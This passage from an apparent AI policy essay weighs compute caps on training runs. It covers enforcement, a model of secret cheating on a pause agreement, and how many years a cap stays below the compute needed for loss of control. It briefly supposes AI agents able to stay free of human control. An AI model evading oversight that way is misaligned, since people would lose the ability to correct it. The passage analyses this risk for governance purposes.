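If the catastrophe is a thousand times worse than the lost benefits, a cap is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is the reasoning behind MIRI's fog. It supports a wide margin but doesn't single out 10^24 FLOP, because it also favours 10^23 over 10^24 as long as the lower cap still reduces the risk by enough. A reader of MIRI's post wrote that superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, and that nobody could practically enforce a cap there. The choice of cap therefore depends as much on enforcement as on the floor.

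The rule also assumes that a lower cap reduces the risk, but governments might abandon an unpopular cap, or a country might break it in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models secret cheating on a pause agreed between two rival countries. As chips accumulate during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so its rival has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if the countries also do matching, verified safety research. If monitoring also costs half as much, it holds for 31.8 months. These figures depend on the model's chosen inputs, but they suggest that setting a cap at the right level isn't enough to make it last for decades.

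Even so, the loss-of-control floor is the better target. A cap can no longer keep people from having useful agents for easily checked work, because developers have passed that floor and released the models. It might still keep people from building agents that can stay free of human control. The cap should probably aim at the floor for bounded loss of control, since waiting for the strict kind would leave no chance to correct a mistake. If that floor is below the floor for unchecked work, the cap would also rule out new agents for that work, which would be its main economic cost.

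A regulator can then choose the margin by asking how long it should last. If the loss-of-control floor takes $L$ FLOP with today's methods, a cap of $C$ stays below it for

$$\frac{\ln (L/C)}{\ln g}$$

years. Suppose that $L$ is 10^26 FLOP, a figure nobody has established. A cap at 10^24 would then last 4.2 years at threefold gains, 2.6 years at sixfold gains and just over a year at sixtyfold gains. A cap at 10^25 would last half as long in each case. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Over that time, threefold gains would use up a factor of 47, so a cap proposed with a hundredfold margin would take effect with a margin of about two.
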